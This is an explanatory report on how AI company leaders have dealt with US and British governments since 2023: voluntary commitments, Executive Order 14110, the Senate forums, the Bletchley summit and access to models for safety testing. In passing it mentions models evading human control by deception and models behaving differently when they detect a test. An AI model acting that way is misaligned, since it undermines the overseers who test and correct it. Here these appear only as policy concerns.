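# AI company leaders' meetings with governments on AI risk, and whether they produce binding commitments

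## What counts as a binding commitment, and how do AI company leaders deal with governments?

Since the spring of 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have met presidents, prime ministers and legislators to discuss the risks of AI. Most of these meetings ended in voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company to a government that no law requires and that carry no penalty of their own. A binding rule is a duty, set by a law, regulation, order or contract, that a court or public authority can enforce. Such rules have come mainly from legislatures.

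The companies involved are mainly frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, known as frontier models. Legal definitions add thresholds of computing power or revenue. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, stepped down from running Google's AI work in August 2026 and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia often attend the same meetings.

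Governments began calling in AI company leaders a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 4 May 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House. Harris (2023) explained the reason for the meeting in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, writing that AI could increase threats to safety and security, infringe civil rights and privacy, and erode trust in democracy. The White House (2023) reported that they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to verify that the systems are safe, and protection against attackers. The chief executives' only reported commitment was to "continue engaging" with the administration.

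### The forms of contact

A private meeting like that one can produce information, a request or a promise. The more concrete news of 4 May was a separate White House announcement, reported by CFO Dive, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face would take part in a public evaluation of AI systems at a hacker conference that summer. The White House published its new measures that morning, so the companies had presumably agreed to this one before the meeting. Some meetings are closer to fact-finding. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November 2026 and pressed them on what they saw in their own research and how much the pace of progress worried them, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

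In a public hearing, members of a legislature question a company leader on the record. US congressional committees can compel a witness to attend, and lying to them is a crime, so a hearing can bring out facts that company leaders would prefer to keep private. It creates no duty for the company beyond answering truthfully. A hearing can contribute to rule-making indirectly, because the legislators asking the questions can also write bills.

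Summits bring many governments and companies together and usually end in a shared text. Britain held the first one on AI safety in November 2023, and Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The host can also be someone outside government. King Charles III gathered AI executives in Scotland in September 2026 and again at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, where they launched ten Dumfries House Principles. As a constitutional monarch, he cannot regulate AI companies, and The National reported that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

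In a formal consultation, an agency publishes questions and anyone, including companies, may answer in writing. A US agency drafting a regulation generally has to consider the significant comments it receives, so a consultation can directly influence a binding rule. Many consultations only collect opinions, though, and companies use them to raise their own priorities. OpenAI (2025) used part of its reply to the White House science office to argue for more power stations, pointing out that China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51.

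Under a testing agreement, a company gives a government body access to a model, so officials can examine the model itself rather than rely on a description of it. The access is usually for pre-release testing, in which the government body or another outside evaluator examines the model before the public can use it. Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its US counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all had agreements with the US body.

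Finally, in registered lobbying, companies pay people to press legislators and officials on particular bills and disclose that they do so. Lobbying can change a binding rule directly, by getting a clause deleted. Companies can also cite promises they made elsewhere to support this kind of persuasion. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor in August 2025 to recommend that the state avoid duplicating other governments' requirements, it cited its commitment to let CAISI evaluate its models and its intention to sign a European code of practice.

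### From statement to enforcement

These contacts can lead to six kinds of outcome, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | Who can create it | Who can cancel it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Whoever signs | Any signatory, for itself | Criticism |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, often at a government's request | The company | Criticism; perhaps a consumer-protection case if it misled the public |
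| Signed agreement with an agency | The company and the agency, within the agency's legal powers | Usually either side | Loss of the agreement; a lawsuit only if the text is an enforceable contract |
| Executive order | The US president | The same president or a later one; Congress by statute; a court | Nothing, unless the order uses a power that an existing law grants |
| Statute | A legislature, normally with the assent of a president, governor or monarch | The legislature; in the United States also a court that finds it unconstitutional | Whatever the text provides: a fine, a court order, a ban |
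| Enforcement action | A regulator, public prosecutor or court, under an existing rule | The authority that brought it, or a court | Payment, or a forced change of conduct |

US state laws have one more weakness. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption.

This ranking is only approximate, because an executive order can be weaker than a contract. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework under which developers may hand over new models for up to thirty days before wider release. The order binds the agencies, but developers can choose not to take part.

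A US president cannot go much further alone. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, and an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president authority over that company's conduct. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he lacked that authority. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it relied on a 1950 law on defence production, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can still act under existing law. The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to require licences for certain Anthropic models, and any agency can write conditions into a contract when it buys AI services. But a president cannot create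 a general duty for the industry, including firms that did not take part, through an informal agreement with six chief executives.

A British prime minister faces the same limit. English judges held in 1610 that the Crown cannot create an offence by proclamation, and ministers today may write regulations only where an Act of Parliament lets them. A prime minister with a Commons majority can usually get an Act passed, which is more than most US presidents can count on, but still needs one. Burnham therefore asked AI companies on 30 November 2026 to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He could promise more on cyber-attacks because the government had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law, that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

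The best argument for voluntary promises is that governments can get them faster than they can pass laws. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. He has an interest in the matter, but the dates support him. The White House obtained its first set of voluntary commitments, from seven companies, within three months of the May 2023 meeting. In California, the governor vetoed the first frontier safety bill, and its successor took effect 23 months after the first was introduced in February 2024.

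### Five tests

Five questions, here called the five tests, show how much a promise or rule is worth.

1. Is the duty specific? Two fair-minded readers should be able to agree on whether the company has done what it had to do, and by when.
2. Can outsiders check? Somebody other than the company needs access to the evidence.
3. Is there a penalty, fixed in advance and large enough to matter?
4. Who can enforce it? There must be a court, regulator or other party with the legal power to act.
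5. Who can cancel it? A duty that the company can drop when it becomes inconvenient gives little protection at the moment when protection matters.

The fourth test determines whether something is binding, and the others whether it is any good. A vague statute is binding but may achieve nothing. A company may change what it does because of a precise promise that outsiders can verify, even though no court would hear a case about it.

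Press wording is a poor guide to whether a commitment is binding. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, which CBS News described as both "morally binding" and voluntary in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the arrangement self-regulatory. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described these deadlines as binding but also reported that nobody knows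 what happens to a company that misses them.

The accord's dates help with the first test, but a company that "aims" to hold a meeting has arguably kept its word even if it fails to hold one. Outsiders may be able to learn whether a company has hired an auditor, but that wouldn't tell them what the auditor found. The accord has a timetable but no enforcer and no known penalty, so it remains a voluntary commitment.

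### One duty in three wordings

Take the duty to let outsiders test a model before release. The three texts that follow are invented, but each resembles something that exists.

A voluntary promise might read, "We will have outside experts test our most capable models before release." Seven companies promised something close to this in 2023. The company decides who counts as an expert, which models are the most capable, how long the testers get, and what to publish. The promise carries no penalty for breaking it, and the company can withdraw it at any time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue companies that mislead the public, so it might act against a firm that advertised tests it never ran, but that case would be about deception, not safety.

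An agency agreement might read, "The company will give the agency access to each new frontier model thirty days before release, and the agency will keep its findings confidential." This is much better on the first test, and better on the second because the agency sees the model, even if the public sees nothing. But an agreement like this normally sets no fine and gives the agency no power to stop a release, and either side can leave. The agency's priorities, and with them the purpose of the testing, may also change without any company breaking its word. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its mission.

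A commitment written as a statute might read, "A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP shall give the agency access thirty days before release. A developer that fails to do so is liable to a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover." A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the law uses the total from training to measure a model's size. The company cannot choose which models the statute covers. An agency with power to demand records can verify the total, the agency or a court can impose the fine, and the company cannot repeal the law.

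Much still depends on the penalty and the threshold. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a 3% penalty is $600 million. If the legislature had instead set a flat maximum of $1 million, that developer would risk at most 0.005% of its annual turnover, and a rushed release could easily be worth more. A FLOP threshold also becomes less effective if developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. The text also requires the developer to admit the testers but not to act on what they find. A proposal that Amodei published in November 2026 would close that gap by giving the government authority to block models that fail independent testing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

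Writing an existing voluntary practice into law is called codification. Legislators have often started from the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them.

### Willingness, requests and rules in force

Reports of these meetings often blur the difference between a government that says it is willing to regulate, a company that says it wants regulation, and a rule in force. In May 2023, Harris expressed willingness to regulate when she spoke of advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation, as CFO Dive reported. She also referred to rules in force when she said that every company must comply with existing laws, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*. Those laws already bound the four companies, but new ones still had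 to be written and passed. In late 2026, companies were still asking Congress for a national law on AI safety.

AI company leaders' requests to governments have become quite detailed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI was pushing for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quoted his view that the moment "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI's requests included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and kept them separate from the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Greg Casar,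 a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

A request for rules can also leave out what would make them binding. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek trade outlet InfoCom, notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It adds that OpenAI's preferred measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, rests on published figures from the company's internal code that third parties cannot verify. As it stands, the proposal does not address the fourth test and only weakly addresses the second.

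California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can go to court over violations. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to it, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the request did not change the law. Even a law the governor has signed may not be in force yet. New York's governor signed that state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

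## What did the White House obtain from AI companies in 2023?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. The commitments never carried a penalty for breaking them, and they outlasted Joe Biden's presidency. Biden also signed an executive order that year, in force for less than fifteen months, that legally required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department.

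### From the May meeting to Apple's signature

At the meeting of 4 May, the chief executives promised only to keep talking. According to the White House, Biden dropped in and told them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Officials also asked them to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, two government documents that do not bind private companies. PYMNTS's *White House Says Companies Must Ensure AI Systems Are Safe* reported that Harris spoke of an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" for safety. CFO Dive named five participants in the public evaluation announced that morning. *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs*, a note by the law firm Akin, adds OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes image generators.

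Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, had not been at the May meeting. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). But the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published the same day, described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

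Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most sell AI tools to businesses or supply the industry, and few were competing to build the most capable general model. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as it prepared to release Apple Intelligence. By then the White House was calling the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

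### The eight commitments

None of the eight commitments explains how to decide whether a company has kept it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions to score companies' compliance. Most of the qualifications are in the explanatory paragraph under each heading, so the headings alone make the promises look firmer than they are.

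Companies first promise to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately try to make a system misbehave or cause harm so that the developer can find its weaknesses. The July text lists risks that deserve "significant attention", including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical machines, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies must draw on independent experts, but the text doesn't specify what finding would stop a release. In the White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, the companies commit to testing AI systems "before their release". The commitment itself refers to a testing regime "for all major public releases" and gives no deadline. A company that brought in its experts a week after launch would contradict the fact sheet, but could still argue that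 it had kept the commitment.

Law firms differed in how new they said this promise was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) refers to "significant new security testing", while WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies already did red-teaming. WilmerHale's description fits OpenAI, which had more than fifty outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

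The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Its only firm duty is to establish or join a forum, which "can" then help companies share information. The text sets no minimum that any company must share, and companies engage with governments "as appropriate". The commitment quickly led Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing, on 26 July 2023.

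The third commitment covers the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies promise to restrict access to staff who need it, run a programme against insider threats, and store the weights securely. These promises are fairly specific, but outsiders can't see any of the measures. The insider-threat programme also only has to match the protection a company gives its other valuable secrets, so a company with poor security could comply with a poor programme. Most developers already had a commercial reason to guard their weights. The commitment covers only unreleased weights, so it had no effect on Meta's practice of publishing them, as it had done with Llama 2 three days before the White House event.

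In the fourth commitment, companies promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They can set up a new scheme that covers unsafe behaviour by a model, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws in software. The second option makes the promise easy to keep. OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April 2023, but it excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

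The fifth commitment is to tell users when AI has produced a picture, video or sound. A company can hide a signal in the content (a watermark) or attach a record to the file showing where it came from (a provenance record). The commitment does not cover text, although ChatGPT had made AI-written text the public's main experience of the technology. The duty to mark content applies to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, and there is no deadline for developing one. Some of the work was already well under way; Adobe and Microsoft, for instance, had helped found a provenance standards body in 2021.

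The sixth commitment requires companies to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, covering its abilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on society. Companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, but the company alone decides when to use it. The commitment also sets no deadline, so a report could appear months after the public starts using the model. OpenAI had published a long safety report with GPT-4, and other developers had published technical papers of varying detail.

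The last two commitments are nearly impossible to break, because a company would have to abandon its own research programme to be clearly in breach. Companies promise to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, and "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. They also agree to support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, which several of them were already doing and advertising.

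The companies that signed in September got softer wording. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), requires red-teaming and information sharing to be consistent with "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality clause in a customer's contract as a reason not to share something. It also requires companies to test for a listed risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This limit has a fair reason, since a photo-editing tool is unlikely to help anyone build a radiological weapon. But the company decides what is relevant, usually before any outsider has seen the model.

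Companies were thus already doing much of what was on the list, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that some already met the commitments. A promise to continue can still be useful, because a company that announced its red-teaming beside the president would be expected to explain why it stopped. But it is much harder to show that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether they would have done it anyway.

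### Which models the promises covered

Both versions have a scope clause that applies wherever a commitment mentions particular models, so it limits the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports.

The July clause covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. All the models on sale that day were therefore exempt. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that future models no more capable than GPT-4 would also be exempt, and that narrower systems seemed to be exempt too. The focus on the frontier was deliberate, since the most capable models are the most likely to have dangers that nobody has yet seen. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes this focus as one of the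 announcement's notable features.

That wording would have covered almost nothing from a company like Salesforce or IBM, which was not about to surpass GPT-4. The September clause instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

Both clauses use the word "current" without explaining whether it means the date of signing or the date of each new release. The July clause covers every later model that beats GPT-4 if "current" means July 2023, but only models that beat all existing ones if it means the release date. The table applies each wording to five releases, regardless of which text each company signed, and relies on what developers claimed about their models at the time.

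| Release | July text, frontier fixed at July 2023 | July text, moving frontier | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 (Anthropic, August 2023), a cheaper and weaker companion to Claude 2 | No | No | No |
| Inflection-2.5 (Inflection, March 2024), close to GPT-4 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, March 2024), ahead of its rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024), level with the best models of that month | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
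| Granite 3.0 8B (IBM, October 2024), a small model for businesses | No | No | Yes |

The July text, which Inflection had signed, did not cover the best model the company had released. The September wording covers that model, but it exempts a large developer's second-best model, even if that model is far more capable than anything IBM makes, because the developer has already made something better.

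Both versions use the phrase "overall more powerful" without naming a test for measuring it. The phrase also leaves a serious gap for biological risk, because a company could reasonably conclude that the commitments did not cover a model that was worse than its predecessor at most tasks but much better at designing proteins.

### The Senate's closed forums

The day after the September signing, Democratic Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened the first of nine AI Insight Forums. He wanted senators to learn about AI from the people building it and from its critics, and then to write laws. The guests on 13 September included Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Pichai and Altman, who had called for licensing of powerful models in Senate testimony that May. Schumer also invited trade union and civil rights leaders, and the heads of three of the new signatories, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir.

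Schumer asked attendees whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and he said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. Musk described an "overwhelming consensus". But this agreement had little content, since companies could support regulation whether they wanted a licensing agency or a light disclosure rule. Attendees also broadly agreed that Congress shouldn't move too fast. Because Schumer held the session in private, the public couldn't hear what each executive would accept. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, refused to attend and objected to the session being private.

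The later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and ended in December 2023. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap in which they recommended that the government work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. They left Senate committees to draft the rules. Around the time of the second forum, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy promoted a bill to require labels on AI-generated content, but Congress did not pass it. The forums did not lead to any law imposing safety duties on frontier developers.

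### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Agencies wrote guidance, tested their own AI tools and hired specialists, more than 200 of them by July 2024, according to the White House. One provision, Section 4.2, applied directly to developers. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

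*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined dual-use foundation models as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control by deception. Models met the definition even if their developers added safeguards for users. Because it is difficult to know before training whether a model will have such abilities, the order also set a provisional threshold that required developers to report on any model trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>.

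A common approximation shows how high the general threshold was:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the same learned numbers as the weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

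6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is 10% below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total becomes 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the developer has to report. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the ones in use. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

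Few models came close at first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Outside estimates suggest that the first released model above the threshold was probably Grok 3, which xAI launched in February 2025. The order still mattered before then because it also covered companies planning such a model, so the government could learn about a training run before the model existed.

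Each covered company had to report on three main subjects, which the Commerce Department later listed in the Federal Register (2024). The first was its current and planned training, including how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. The third was the results of relevant red-team tests and what the company had done to improve those results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

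Much of this overlaps with the July commitments, in which companies promised the public that they would red-team their models and protect the weights. The order required the largest developers to give the government evidence about both. It did not require a model to pass any test, and it gave nobody the power to block a release.

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about whether US industry can support national defence. Officials therefore gave a military justification in the Federal Register, arguing that weapons makers would depend on AI models and that the government needed to know whether these were reliable and secure. The Act allows the government to demand records and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier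 developer, but its managers have reason to take the possibility of prison seriously.

On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the disclosure requirements among its completed actions. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent system in which companies would report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. It had not finalized the proposal when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the executive order within hours.

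### The commitments and the order under the five tests

| Test | 2023 commitments | Reporting duty in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Mostly not. The promises on weights and public reports are the clearest. | Largely. It had a numerical threshold and a list of subjects. |
| Can outsiders check? | Only through what companies choose to publish. Nobody monitors them. | The Commerce Department could demand records. The public saw nothing, because the reports were confidential. |
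| Is there a penalty? | None of its own | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody can enforce the promises as such. | The federal government, through the courts |
| Who can cancel it? | Each company, for itself | The president, at any time |

The promises on model weights are also among the hardest to check, so doing well on the first test can have little practical value. Several companies published the commitments under their own names, as OpenAI did in *Moving AI governance forward*, which could help the Federal Trade Commission if it ever brought a deception case.

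The order did much better on the first four tests but failed the fifth. A change of president was enough to end it, without companies having to lobby for a vote in Congress or win a lawsuit. Trump's revocation of the order did not undo the companies' promises, as Wang and colleagues note. Companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. It is unclear from the text whether a state or European law would count.

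### Why officials began with promises

The administration's main reason for seeking voluntary commitments was speed. It stressed that companies were acting "immediately", while an executive order was still in preparation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". Officials also had diplomatic reasons. They consulted twenty governments about the commitments, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Brazil, and wanted them to support an international code of conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures can also let companies try several methods before a government fixes one in law. In 2023 nobody had a settled method for testing whether a model was dangerous, and the commitments describe such testing as an open scientific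 problem.

Critics answered that promises can't replace rules if companies face no consequences for breaking them. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) reported expert scepticism about their "lack of teeth". Wang and colleagues add that a public pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Another drawback is political, since voluntary guidelines could ease the pressure for top-down control if companies followed them in good faith. The commentary *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* made this point while welcoming the commitments, but still concluded that laws were necessary.

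Biden signed the executive order quickly, 101 days after the July announcement, and its reporting requirement covered two of the subjects on which companies had made promises. But the critics were right about legislation. Officials had said in July that they would pursue a bipartisan law, yet Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models when Biden left office, so Trump could remove the only binding part by revoking the order.

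## What has Britain obtained from its meetings with AI company leaders since 2023?

Britain's main gain from these meetings is that AISI's scientists can test some frontier models before their public release. The companies give this access voluntarily. By early December 2026, Parliament had passed no law requiring companies to meet safety duties when they train frontier models, although Labour had promised one before winning the 2024 election. General laws on data protection, consumer rights and discrimination apply to AI companies, as they did before ChatGPT.

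### The Downing Street meeting of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, twenty days after Harris's meeting in Washington, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. In a joint statement, they said they had discussed voluntary steps the companies were considering, how countries could work together on safety and regulation, and risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The company leaders agreed to work with the government so that its approach could keep up with the technology.

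The statement's mention of existential threats attracted most of the attention, and a government that acknowledges such a danger in writing may find it harder to do nothing later. But the statement promised little more than the "continue engaging" of the White House meeting. It named no model, test or deadline, and it did not commit the companies to hand over any information or Sunak to propose a law.

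Sunak's policy was to avoid a new law. Eight weeks before the meeting, his government had issued a white paper asking existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, to apply five broad principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Ministers said they would not give the principles legal force at first, so a company would not break any law by ignoring them. No regulator was responsible for supervising frontier developers.

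### The promise of early access

Sunak obtained something more useful within three weeks. On 12 June 2023 he told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was for a new government taskforce with £100 million to spend, which became AISI that November.

The companies promised early "or" priority access, so either could satisfy the promise. Early access suggests that officials see a model before its release, while priority access could mean going to the front of the queue for a model already on sale. Sunak announced the promise in a speech, without a detailed text setting out which models it covered or how long the testers would have. A company that gave officials generous access to its public product could therefore say it had kept its promise.

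Sunak's announcement did not settle what kind of access testers would get, which matters as much as when they get it. Testers who use the same version as the public learn how the model behaves with its safeguards on. To learn what it could do for someone who got around those safeguards, they need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Some questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, are easier to study with access to its internal workings, which companies guard closely.

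### Three texts from the Bletchley Park summit

A week before the summit of 1–2 November 2023, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He wanted the summit to produce a shared view of the risks and a way for governments to examine the models. The summit produced two texts, and the companies published their safety policies in the days before it.

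| Text | Who endorsed it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies, 27 October | Seven companies, each for its own policy | Each company's practices, set against a list of topics from the government | None; a company can rewrite its policy |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | The risks of frontier AI and cooperation between states | None; it is a political declaration, not a treaty |
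| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Ten countries and the European Union, with leading developers; China did not take part | A role for governments in testing models before and after release | None; the British chair wrote it to record what a session had agreed |

In the declaration, the states warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said that the developers of those models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. No company signed it, and the states did not commit to passing laws, so a government could do nothing without breaching it. Its achievement was diplomatic, since the United States and China both signed the same description of the danger. The countries also agreed to meet again, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

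Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, requested the company policies, and the seven companies that had made the first White House commitments in July responded. On the same day, the government published its own guide to good practice, which covered nine topics. Six largely repeated the White House list, including red-teaming, protection of model weights and labels on AI-generated content. The other three were controls on training data, monitoring for misuse, and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger.

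Capability scaling is the idea behind today's safety frameworks. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Donelan's request helped with the second test, because outsiders could now compare the companies' policies with one another and with the government's guide. But she had asked the companies only to describe what they did and had set no minimum standard, so a company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly.

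The testing statement came closest to imposing a duty. In it, the governments and the developers present accepted that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models, particularly for risks to national security and society. The developers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak called this a historic agreement and said that companies should no longer "mark their own homework". The statement does not specify how long before release a company must provide a model, in what form, or what the company must do if the testers find something dangerous.

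Three days earlier, Biden had ordered the US Commerce Department to demand safety test results from developers of the largest models. The order would give US officials the legal power to see results, but no right to run their own tests. Sunak had a promise that British officials could join in the testing, but no power to demand anything.

### Access to models after the summit

AISI started as a research body. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so it can't stop a release. Whether it can examine a model before release depends on the developer.

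Problems with access became public within months. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing AISI to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without AISI testing them first. Google DeepMind had allowed access closer to what Sunak had described.

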